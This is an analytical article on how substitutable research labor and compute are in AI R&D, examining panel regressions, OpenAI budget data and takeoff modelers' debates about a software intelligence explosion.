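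Labs had reasons besides price to train larger models. Investors gave them more money, competitors were scaling up, and larger models kept turning out to be more capable. Suppose the true σ is 0.5 and the relative price of labor rises by 73 percent a year. The price change alone would then raise compute per employee by about 32 percent a year. If the other reasons also tripled compute per employee every year, the regression would give a σ of about 2.5, close to the published estimate, even though labor and compute are complements. Tripling is a lot, but not absurd when training compute across the industry grew four- to fivefold a year.

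The published slope also implies a strange spending history. At a σ of 2.583, each time the relative price doubles, compute per employee rises sixfold and spending on research compute per dollar of pay triples. If the relative price rose 100-fold over the decade, spending on research compute per dollar of pay would have risen about 1,500-fold. A lab that spent a dollar on research compute for each dollar of pay in 2024 would have spent less than a tenth of a cent for each dollar of pay in 2014.

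That is hard to believe of any lab that trained neural networks. More likely, the data track the size of released models, which were tiny in 2014, while the labs' total use of compute grew more slowly. The data would then understate research compute much more in the early years than in later ones, making the estimate of σ too high.

The usual remedy is a separate constant for each year, which removes anything that affects all labs equally, but it would be hard to use here. With 27 observations, 11 years and four labs, it would leave only about 12 observations' worth of information to estimate the slope. The years 2014 and 2015 would contribute almost nothing, because DeepMind was the only one of the four labs with data then. The slope would depend on differences between labs within a year, many of which come from guesses about salaries and which chips each lab used. A single linear trend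 would add only one coefficient, but the paper does not report that version either.

Training compute also follows the trend, so controlling for it removes much of the problem. But cheaper compute is one reason labs trained larger models, and holding model size fixed discards that part of the response. Under the one-third rule, it discards the entire response of research compute, which cannot change unless training compute does. The compute specification therefore treats all the growth in model size that accompanied falling prices as a response to them, while the frontier-experiments specification treats none of it that way. Some of the growth presumably was a response, but these data are not enough to determine how much.

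The relative price and model size also rise together, which makes their effects difficult to separate. The coefficient on the relative price depends on the years in which chip prices and model sizes departed from their usual relationship. Some of those departures are artifacts of how Whitfill and Wu built the data. For example, a lab that released no major model in a year appears to have stopped scaling while compute kept getting cheaper.

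### The authors' changing preference

In the original forum post, Whitfill and Wu wrote that they would choose the frontier-experiments specification if they had to pick one. They concluded that "compute could majorly bottleneck the intelligence explosion", but they did not change their minds hugely, given the quality of the data and the small number of firms.

They preferred it because adding training compute changed the coefficient on the relative price. If the compute specification were correct, compute per employee would depend only on the relative price and random error, so adding training compute would not have changed the coefficient.

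A footnote called this reasoning "far from airtight". If both specifications are wrong, adding a control can make an estimate more biased. For example, controlling for model size can hide a real response to prices, because prices affect model size.

A further difficulty, which the footnote does not mention, is that any error in a lab's training compute is also an error in its research compute, since Whitfill and Wu calculate one from the other. If Epoch AI's figure for some year is ten times too low, both sides of the regression are too low by the same factor. The shared error then appears as an effect of training compute and makes b positive. Because training compute rose along with the relative price, a positive b lowers the estimate of σ, even if the compute specification is correct.

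Shared errors would have to be large to explain the whole change. The table puts b between 0.59 and 0.92. If its true value were zero, errors would have to make up 59 to 92 percent of the variation in training compute that is not explained by prices and lasting differences between labs. That is probably too much, even with missing models and training runs assigned to the wrong year. The drop in σ is therefore some evidence against the compute specification, but weaker evidence than if Whitfill and Wu had measured research compute separately.

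In the paper that followed the post, Whitfill and Wu no longer favor either specification. They repeat the argument about adding a control, without the footnote, but also note that the compute specification "has relatively better data". They conclude that if progress depends on frontier-scale experiments, a shortage of compute may hold it back even when AI systems do the cognitive work. Progress may depend less on compute if researchers can learn enough from smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu do not explain why they dropped their earlier preference.

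Later papers have mostly cited the result that Whitfill and Wu preferred in their forum post. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites the study for the possibility that experimental compute strongly complements research labor, but does not mention the estimate that the two are substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, list the study among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration, citing it for the claim that more cognitive labor may require more experimental compute. They also write that it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute increases with training compute, the assumption that separates the two specifications.

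## Estimates from growth rates and cost shares

Other estimates of how labor and compute combine use research output or the way labs divide their budgets, and they need much less data than the panel regressions. Most of them assume a value of σ instead of estimating it. But OpenAI's budgets from two periods allow a rough check on the panel estimates, and the estimate of 2.58 fits them poorly.

### Ho and Whitfill's growth calculation

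In their 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill estimate the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), from growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, growing research input must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The return is then the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research input:

λ/(1 − φ) = g_A / [s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_L]

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the yearly growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, research compute and research labor, in natural logarithms. The weight s is the percentage by which research input rises when a lab has one percent more compute. Ho and Whitfill set it equal to compute's share of research spending, which is correct if labs minimize their costs. Their figures are for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, except the figure for algorithmic progress, which comes from studies of language models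 in general.

| Quantity | Value | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | 1.3 | 3.7-fold a year |
| Growth of staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold a year |
| Compute's share of research spending | 0.67 | two thirds |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 | threefold a year |

Research input therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, and the return is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. In a software intelligence explosion, however, only labor grows. Under Ho and Whitfill's Cobb-Douglas baseline, labor's contribution stays at a third, so the return falls to 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1.

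This calculation assumes that σ is 1, so it cannot be evidence for that value. The 0.96 would be the same for any σ, because it describes growth at the labs' actual mix of inputs. The 0.32 is also right for any σ when labor first starts to grow faster than compute. As labor continues to grow faster, its contribution shrinks if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

| σ | Return when only labor grows, at the start | The same, after labor has grown 1,000-fold |
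|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2.58 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

Even at a σ of 2.58, the return stays just below 1, but the data are much too rough for such a small gap to be meaningful. The compute share is one source of uncertainty. OpenAI's reported $700 million in salaries and $1 billion in research compute for 2024 give a share of 59 percent. Ho and Whitfill get about 75 percent by counting only research staff but including their equity and a broader set of research costs. Raising the share from 59 to 75 percent lowers the full return only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.93, but lowers the labor-only return from 0.40 to 0.23.

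The growth rates matter more. Ho and Whitfill take the 1.3 growth rate from OpenAI's yearly spending on compute. If that is growth in dollars, and the price of compute fell by, say, 30 percent a year, the amount of compute grew faster and the return is about 0.8. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. That is growth of only 0.59, which would give a return of about 1.6. Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list some from threefold to tenfold a year, and tenfold would give a return of 2.0.

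The labor-only return stays below 1 after each of these changes, reaching at most 0.66. So if σ is 1 and better algorithms don't help experiments, the case against an explosion is stronger than it looks from the 0.96. If better algorithms help experiments as much as they help AI researchers, as Davidson argued, the full return applies, and it could easily be above or below 1.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are limited. They count only a lab's own staff and chips as inputs, but OpenAI also builds on academic research. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, an idea that owes a lot to work in computer vision. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the labs' have, so including them would lower the growth of research input and raise the estimated return. For output, Ho and Whitfill have only an average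 growth rate, so they have to assume that progress continued at a constant rate, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

They also tried using the number of published papers as the research input for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates of the return were above 1 in all three fields, with very wide margins of error. The same Cobb-Douglas correction divides these estimates by three, which brings them all below 1.

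### What σ predicts for budgets

A single cost share reveals nothing about σ, but two cost shares from times with different prices do. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a lab that minimizes its costs has compute per employee proportional to (w/r)^σ, where w is pay and r is the price of compute. Multiplying by r/w turns quantities into dollars:

rK/(wH) = constant × (w/r)^(σ − 1)

The left side is the lab's compute spending per dollar of pay. If pay rises tenfold relative to the price of compute, this ratio changes as follows.

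| σ | Compute spending per dollar of pay |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Halves |
| 0.89 | Falls by about 22% |
| 1 | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | Rises about 3-fold |
| 2.58 | Rises about 38-fold |

This is the logic of the compute specification again, but it applies to dollars, which companies sometimes disclose.

### OpenAI's budget, 2016 to 2024

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to file public tax returns. Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces the return for 2018, when OpenAI had 113 employees and no income from products. It spent $15.4 million on salaries and benefits and $30.6 million on cloud computing that year. For 2016, a summary from Civic Intelligence lists $7.1 million for pay and $4.2 million for everything else, so compute cost at most $4.2 million. The 2018 return can be used to set an upper limit for 2017 in the same way.

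The series ends in 2018. According to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, the nonprofit's total expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and a related organization began to pay much of its senior staff's compensation. The next usable figures are the reported $700 million in salaries for 2024 and Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion in R&D compute. The $5 billion is the right figure to compare with the 2018 cloud bill because both cover experiments and final training runs.

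| Year | Pay | Compute | Compute per dollar of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $7.1 million | At most $4.2 million | At most $0.59 |
| 2017 | $15.8 million | At most $12.9 million | At most $0.82 |
| 2018 | $15.4 million | $30.6 million | $1.98 |
| 2024, salaries only | $700 million | $5 billion | $7.10 |
| 2024, if salaries are 40% of pay | $1.75 billion | $5 billion | $2.90 |

The last row uses Whitfill and Wu's assumption about salaries. It is probably the fairer comparison, because a nonprofit has no shares to give its staff.

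None of the published papers compares these budgets with the estimates of σ, so this arithmetic is new and rough. The panel results imply that pay rose by about 73 percent a year relative to the price of compute, or about 27-fold between 2018 and 2024. If σ were 2.58, OpenAI's compute spending per dollar of pay would have risen about 185-fold, from $1.98 to roughly $370. If σ were 0.7, the ratio would have fallen to about $0.74. It was actually between $2.90 and $7.10, which implies a σ between 1.1 and 1.4.

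The price trend is itself an estimate, but a σ of 2.58 would be too high even if the trend were slower. If the relative price rose only tenfold in those six years, the budgets imply a σ of 1.2 to 1.6, while a σ of 2.58 would still predict about $76 of compute per dollar of pay.

Starting from 2016 gives higher values of σ, because compute was a smaller part of the budget then. With the 73 percent trend, σ is at least 1.4 to 1.6, and it could be higher because the figure for compute spending in 2016 is an upper limit. But for σ to be 2.58, OpenAI would have had to spend less than $50,000 on compute that year, which is hard to believe of a lab with a $7 million payroll.

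The same budgets can be compared with the price of a near-frontier experiment. If OpenAI's training runs grew fivefold a year, the top of the industry-wide range, each such experiment became nearly 600 times as expensive relative to pay between 2018 and 2024. Spending on experiments per dollar of pay rose only 1.4- to 3.6-fold, which implies a σ of 0.8 to 0.9, whereas the frontier-experiments specification gives −0.10. Faster growth in training runs would bring the result even closer to 1.

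So the two specifications nearly agree when we use real budgets instead of inferred ones. If the division of spending between pay and compute is constant, σ is 1 whichever price one uses, and OpenAI's division changed far less than either price did. Compute made up 66 percent of its combined spending on pay and compute in 2018, almost exactly the share that Ho and Whitfill assume for recent years. If one also counts better algorithms as a fall in the price of compute, with efficiency doubling every eight months, the estimate for the compute specification drops to between 1.0 and 1.1.

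The tax return also supports the suspicion that the panel data understate research compute most in the early years, which would make the estimate of 2.58 too high. Extrapolating back from the 2024 budget with the panel's slope implies that OpenAI spent about 4 cents on compute per dollar of pay in 2018, but the tax return shows $1.98.

Two budgets from one company are still weak evidence. The 2024 figures come from press reports and are partly projections, and OpenAI grew from a research nonprofit into a large business between the two budgets. A single project can also distort a year's figures. Compute spending per dollar of pay rose at least 2.4-fold between 2017 and 2018, when OpenAI was scaling up a system to play the video game Dota 2, so the choice of project may have affected this ratio more than prices did. As in the panel, any compute that OpenAI bought for reasons other than price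 makes compute and labor look more substitutable than they are.

### Earlier estimates from papers and benchmarks

Three years before the panel study, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated σ from published research rather than company data in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). They collected 151 computer vision models that classified images or located objects in them, from papers published between 2012 and 2021. For each model, they recorded its training compute and its improvement over the baselines researchers were using at the time.

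Researchers' human capital was harder to measure. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference from its authors' track records. The network compressed all its information about a paper's authors into a single number, which served as the measure of human capital.

Among models from the same period, they found that 1 percent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human capital with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. Doubling both would thus speed up progress by 34 to 39 percent, which corresponds to a λ of just under 0.5 in the growth equation. Across all their models, compute's implied share of an efficient research budget was 29 to 44 percent, whereas equipment accounts for less than 20 percent of research budgets in most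 American science and engineering.

These figures assume Cobb-Douglas, but Besiroglu and colleagues tested that assumption. They added a variable to the regression, the squared difference between the logarithms of human capital and compute. Its coefficient should be zero if σ is 1, positive if σ is higher and negative if it is lower. The estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly higher for the tasks with the most data.

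That agrees with OpenAI's budgets, but the result partly describes how accuracy depends on scale, while forecasters want to know how experiments lead to better algorithms. The study counts only the compute used in the final training run, and a larger run makes a model more accurate even if the researchers have no new ideas. The human capital measure also has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, and stretching or compressing its scale would change the estimate of σ.

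Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, asked why AI papers and patents had doubled only every ten years when computing resources doubled every two. They explain the difference with a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives compute a weight of 0.2, so doubling compute every two years contributes one doubling of output every ten.

Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.2 from American national accounts for 2017, in which employees received about 80 percent of the value added by the R&D services industry, rather than fitting it to the data. They measure compute as the country's total stock of computing power and labor as the number of people working as computer scientists and systems analysts. They fit only the overall level of each curve. The formula accounts for 88 percent of the variation in papers and 93 percent in patents, but only 66 to 79 percent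 in chess ratings, two standard benchmarks and an index they built from thousands of other benchmarks.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two series that grow steadily for decades will fit each other well. The formula's errors are more interesting. If σ were below 1, additional compute would matter less as compute became abundant, and output would fall behind the formula. Papers and patents roughly follow this pattern, with output above the formula in earlier decades and below it in the last one. The benchmarks show the opposite pattern, as they would if σ were above 1. However, Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI research always used the same fraction of the country's computing power, although they think this fraction has grown a lot. Sales by the chipmaker Nvidia rose from 1 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18 percent in 2022. If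 AI research used more compute than the formula allows for, that would explain the benchmarks without any change in σ.

These sources disagree more about compute's share than about σ. Putting each share into Ho and Whitfill's calculation shows how much that matters.

| Basis for the share | Compute's share | Return when only labor grows |
|---|---|---|
| American R&D industry, 2017 (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 20% | 0.94 |
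| Computer vision papers (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 29–44% | 0.80–0.59 |
| OpenAI's tax return, 2018 | 66% | 0.32 |
| OpenAI, 2024 (Ho and Whitfill) | 59–75% | 0.40–0.23 |

The OpenAI figures are the most relevant to forecasts, because they come from a frontier lab and count only pay and compute. The national accounts cover every kind of commercial research, most of which needs few chips.

### The 2026 calibration

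In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on their general condition for acceleration by asking how much a more capable model has to help research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Progress accelerates if the product of three quantities is above 1:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and compute have all roughly tripled each year.
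- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, meaning that each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. This comes from the effect of training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms work the same way.
- The response of research effort to capability is the unknown.

Each ECI point therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At that level, a model that is one point better leads to algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient, which add another point.

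For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, or 2 to 4 percent per point.

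The comparison is less secure if algorithmic efficiency grows faster. At tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. They also expect the response to keep rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

σ affects how fast the response fades once experiments become scarce, but it makes little difference today. The next table starts from Ho and Whitfill's shares and shows how much research input a lab gains by adding labor while holding compute fixed.

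| σ | 4 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 1.8 times | 170 times |

A fourfold gain in staff productivity thus adds only about 2 to 4 percent to research effort per ECI point, whatever σ is. We can therefore learn little about σ by observing AI's contribution to research today, although the forecast for a thousandfold increase depends almost entirely on σ. Cunningham and colleagues judged the panel results inconclusive and have no better estimate.

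They also suggest estimating the response from cost shares. The response should equal the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies suggest that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 35 percent more copies. If so, labs would have to spend between half and nearly all of their R&D budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold.

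The share of spending that goes to AI researchers will rise for a while in any case, as AI takes over work from human staff. After that, its direction will depend on σ. If σ is above 1, the share will keep growing as each dollar buys more of the AI researchers' work. If σ is below 1, spending will shift towards experiments, and the response to better models will weaken as those models become more capable.

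## Takeoff modelers' arguments from past scaling

The cost shares and growth rates come from labs with at most a few thousand employees. Takeoff modelers, who forecast how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research, have to predict what a workforce thousands of times larger could do. Many expect labor to replace compute more easily than the frontier-experiments estimate implies. They base this mostly on how AI research works and how it has grown so far.

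Davidson made the fullest case in an April 2025 article for Forethought. Whitfill and Wu posted their estimates two months later, so Davidson was responding to the estimate from manufacturing, a σ of about 0.7. He gave seven reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research, ordered roughly from least to most important.

### Why AI research might differ from a factory

Some of Davidson's reasons concern how far to trust estimates of σ borrowed from other settings. He notes that the data are messy and that studies often cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range.

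The panel of AI labs does better on this count. Compute per employee quadrupled each year, by a rough calculation from the panel's published slopes. But that ratio rose, and the case that matters is one in which it falls. Multiplying labor by a thousand while the stock of chips stays fixed would undo about five years of that growth.

Davidson also points out that estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because production methods adapt. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, the new workers at first get in each other's way, but over time the factory reorganizes to use them well. In Jones's model, σ is 1 in the long run. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize AI research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if finding better methods takes experiments, which the AI researchers would have to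 run on the same chips.

His last reason, one of those he weighs most, is that a lab can improve AI in several ways and needs only one to work. It could extrapolate from small experiments, design better ones, generate training data, or build better scaffolding, which is software that helps an existing model carry out long tasks. Each route has its own σ, and a lab would put its extra labor into the one with the highest. Compute would then hold back progress only if it held back every route. The argument is sound but incomplete, because some routes may stop producing gains early. Scaffolding, for instance, can improve results only as far as the underlying model allows.

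### The maximum speed of progress

Davidson bases his preferred range for ρ mainly on how fast he thinks algorithms could improve if a lab had unlimited, superintelligent researchers but only today's chips. Those researchers could shrink experiments, stop failing ones early, optimize every piece of software and come up with much better ideas. He finds it implausible that the maximum is below 10 times today's speed, and somewhat doubts that it is below 30 times. With equal weights on labor and compute, a maximum of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.3 and a maximum of 30 to about −0.2. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

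This range depends on giving labor and compute equal weight. If compute has two thirds of the weight, as OpenAI's budgets suggest, a maximum speedup of 10 requires a ρ of about −0.18, and a maximum of 30 requires about −0.12. Combined with those budgets, Davidson's intuitions about speed therefore imply that the relationship between labor and compute is even closer to Cobb-Douglas than he thinks.

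But the intuitions are the weak point, and Davidson says a skeptic could accept a low maximum. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports the views of five AI researchers on a lab where 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every human researcher, providing 900 times the labor. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, yet thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. If software accounts for half of recent progress, software would improve 4 to 40 times as fast. In the equal-weights formula, with no penalty for working in parallel, this corresponds to a σ between about 0.7 and 1.05. The low end matches the manufacturing estimate that Davidson was arguing against.

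Davidson concluded that there was a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. By an explosion he meant at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without needing more hardware. If efficiency has been growing threefold a year, this is more than ten years' worth of gains, so software would have to improve at over ten times its usual speed for the whole year. The manufacturing estimate, which limits the speedup to a factor of 6, rules this out unless better algorithms raise that ceiling by reducing the compute that experiments need.

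Davidson also argued that the exact value of ρ within his range hardly matters until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, though, it makes some difference earlier. With 1,000 times the labor, research input rises 10-fold at a ρ of −0.2 and 32-fold at a ρ of 0. With 100,000 times the labor, it rises 20-fold and about 320-fold, respectively. The threefold difference at 1,000 times the labor is small next to the other uncertainties in a takeoff forecast, but it could decide whether an explosion meets Davidson's definition.

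### Compute has grown much faster than labor

In the LessWrong comments on Forethought's article, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave another argument for a high σ. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, while the number of people doing frontier research had grown by only three or four orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, he argued, such unequal growth would mean that either researchers were nearly useless in 2012 for lack of compute, or compute is nearly useless today for lack of researchers.

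The CES formula shows how strong this argument is. Suppose labor and compute matter equally today, so that one percent more of either raises research input by half a percent. Suppose also that compute has grown by eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and labor by three. The formula then gives the value of labor in 2012.

| ρ | σ | Gain in 2012 from 1% more labor | Research input in 2012 with unlimited labor |
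|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.01% | 1.03 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.09% | 1.6 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 0.24% | 16 times |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | no ceiling |

Under the manufacturing estimate in the first row, an unlimited number of brilliant researchers in 2012 would have sped up AI research by less than 3 percent. That is very hard to believe, because the field was about to discover many better ways to train neural networks. Assuming instead that researchers and compute mattered equally in 2012 also gives an implausible result. Unlimited compute would then speed up research by less than 3 percent today, even though labs spend more on compute than on staff.

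Greenblatt also argued that if extra labor would have helped a few years ago, when labs had 100 times less compute, then a low σ implies that labs now have compute to spare. They could add a great deal of labor before reaching the limits that applied then. By his figures, compute per researcher has grown about 100,000-fold since 2012, so even a thousandfold increase in labor would leave each researcher with 100 times as much compute as in 2012.

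Davidson called the argument "pretty compelling" against the simple version of the formula, where the inputs are labor and total compute. He said it moved him further toward a ρ above −0.2. He did not accept a related criticism, that he had assumed labs were not already short of one input. He argued that both inputs must be valuable now, because labs pay high salaries and their researchers keep asking for more compute. Others in the discussion doubted that salaries show this, since a famous researcher also helps a company raise money.

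A coauthor of the panel study replied that σ cannot be inferred from unequal growth alone, because compute also became far cheaper relative to labor. This is right, but accounting for prices supports Greenblatt's argument. If pay rose by 73 percent a year relative to the price of compute, as the panel results imply, it rose about 1,200-fold in 13 years. A 100,000-fold increase in compute per researcher then implies a σ of about 1.6, and a 10,000-fold increase, which assumes the faster growth in labor, implies about 1.3. These values are close to those from OpenAI's budgets and share their main weakness, which is that labs also bought compute for reasons other than price.

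Software libraries and coding assistants have surely made researchers more productive, but not by enough to support another defense of a low σ, that effective labor has kept up with compute. That would require tools to have made each researcher 10,000 to 100,000 times more productive since 2012.

### The reply from near-frontier experiments

Davidson thought the bottleneck argument could still hold despite Greenblatt's objection if the second input is near-frontier experiments, as in the frontier-experiments specification. He counted experiments that use 1 percent as much compute as the largest training run. Since training runs have grown along with labs' total compute, he guessed that the number of such experiments had stayed level or fallen slightly over the decade. Labor had grown perhaps 100-fold, but effective labor had grown only about tenfold, because average quality fell and researchers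 increasingly duplicated each other's work.

A tenfold change in the ratio of inputs is much easier to reconcile with complements than a 100,000-fold change. If labor and experiments mattered equally a decade ago and ρ is −0.4, one percent more labor today still raises research input by 0.28 percent, and unlimited labor would multiply it by 2.3. Davidson found this roughly realistic. This version also fits labs' growing spending on compute.

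However, the defense works only if researchers and compute are moderate complements. If σ were 0.2, much closer to the panel's estimate for this specification, the same tenfold change would make extra labor practically worthless today, and labs would be unlikely to compete so hard for researchers. So, on Davidson's own guesses, the history of AI research fits a σ of about 0.7 for near-frontier experiments much better than a σ of zero.

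Greenblatt had already objected that models of this kind make "a somewhat crazy prediction". If compute can limit progress but labor cannot, and the benefit of extra labor tops out at a level that does not depend on compute, then a lab that expands both together will eventually gain nothing from more labor. The near-frontier version implies the same if training runs grow as fast as compute, because the number of experiments then stays fixed while labor grows. At a ρ of −0.4, another hundredfold increase in labor reduces the gain from one percent more labor from 0.28 percent to 0.06 percent.

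Davidson did not find this so strange, because very small experiments may stop being informative as training runs grow, and there may be a limit to how well anyone can design the large ones. But he doubted that either limit would matter before progress was ten times faster.

### Do experiments have to be near the frontier?

In his article, Davidson had argued against the near-frontier version of the bottleneck argument. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it has not.

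A commenter answered that the number of experiments each lab can run is what matters. A lab that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full run. Davidson replied, without much confidence, that OpenAI's largest training runs in 2015 used far less than 10 percent of its compute and that this was no longer true. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 took about 8 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments at OpenAI may therefore have fallen. The argument from history depends on the size of any drop, which nobody has measured.

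It is harder to settle whether small experiments can replace large ones. Davidson asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models, or models that use tools, by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2. Models that small may lack the behavior researchers want to improve, in which case the experiments would show nothing. Many ideas also help small models but don't help large ones or make them worse. One commenter guessed that labs usually test a new algorithm at a minimum of a hundredth of the final scale before relying on it.

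Greenblatt objected that a strict version of this view would make nearly all past algorithmic progress irrelevant to future AI, since researchers made it on much smaller models. Yet labs still use the Transformer and other designs from years ago. He also suggested that automated researchers could aim for smaller models, such as ones trained with about 10^25 operations. He estimated that this would mean giving up perhaps a factor of 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a fast enough lab could make up. More likely, some improvements carry over to larger models and some do not, so the useful supply of experiments has grown, but more slowly than total compute.

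### A lab with slower researchers

The argument from past growth concerns real changes in inputs. Greenblatt also used a thought experiment. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, develops it at length. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of work by one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
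|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier lab | Typical of a frontier lab | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

The 50 years stand for researchers who think 50 times as fast for one year. Most people would expect the slow company to make much less progress than the normal one. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that, by symmetry, people should expect the automated company to make much more. If it didn't, extra thinking would have to stop being useful at almost exactly the level that human labs have reached, which would be a strange coincidence. Greenblatt thinks a software explosion is likely if the automated company would be more than 15 times as fast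 as the normal one.

Davidson called an earlier form of this argument probably the strongest one against the near-frontier version. A defender of that version would have to claim that the slow company has all the compute it can use. Davidson doubted this, because the company could still use more compute to search automatically through many designs or to run every experiment at large scale. Evolution produced intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error, without any researchers. But he did not think the argument was decisive. Human labs might have reached the level where labor stops helping much, and the fact that researchers now ask for more compute is some evidence that they are not in the slow company's position.

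The comparison is also hard to make fairly. The slow company has 625,000 chips per researcher, and a commenter pointed out that no lab today would know what to do with them. AI research did adapt to enormous changes in compute, but over years. A slow company that had always worked this way would have automated much more of its experimentation and would do better than one that started tomorrow, which is Jones's distinction between the short and the long run. This weakens the intuition that the slow company would be hopeless, and therefore the reason to expect so much from the automated one. But it also suggests that an automated company would improve as it learned to use its researchers.

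### Faster and smarter researchers

The thought experiment changes researchers' speed and skill as well as their number, but Whitfill and Wu's data contain only changes in number. Whitfill acknowledged that they had treated labor as uniform and said he wanted to think more about quality.

Davidson had criticized all the economic estimates for leaving out researchers' speed and skill. He cited a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a lab's best employee instead of its median one. In the equal-weights formula, matching that speedup by hiring would take a hundredfold increase in staff at a ρ of −0.2. At a ρ of −0.4, no increase in staff would be enough, because the most that hiring can speed up progress is slightly less than sixfold. If the guess is even roughly right, a formula that measures researchers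 only by their number leaves out a very large effect.

Better researchers may also learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as running more experiments. If superhuman researchers learned ten times as much from every experiment, the ceiling on research input would be ten times as high, even if labor and experiments were perfect complements. A lab could then escape the bottleneck without replacing experiments with labor, and σ would be no larger.

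How far this can go is unknown. The survey asked researchers to guess about the range of skill they know from their own colleagues, but an intelligence explosion depends on skill far beyond that range. Speed is also limited, because a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish. Whitfill suggested treating effective labor as a function of the number of human researchers, the compute used to run AI researchers, and the compute used to train them, which determines their quality. He did not know the function's shape.

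### What the takeoff models assume

Two months after the panel estimates appeared, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) presented a takeoff model with σ set to exactly 1, which it calls an important assumption. An earlier Forethought report had used the same value, and Davidson had written in April that 1 was probably a bit too high. The new model did not use the panel's estimates or the lower values in Davidson's range.

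The model starts with the same 900-fold increase in labor that the five AI researchers considered, and it holds compute for experiments fixed. Three uncertain quantities then drive the result:

- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The return to research when only labor grows is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so progress has about a 60 percent chance of accelerating after the initial speed-up.
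- Software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and returns decline along the way.

Forethought ran many simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. It estimated about a 60 percent chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years' worth would.

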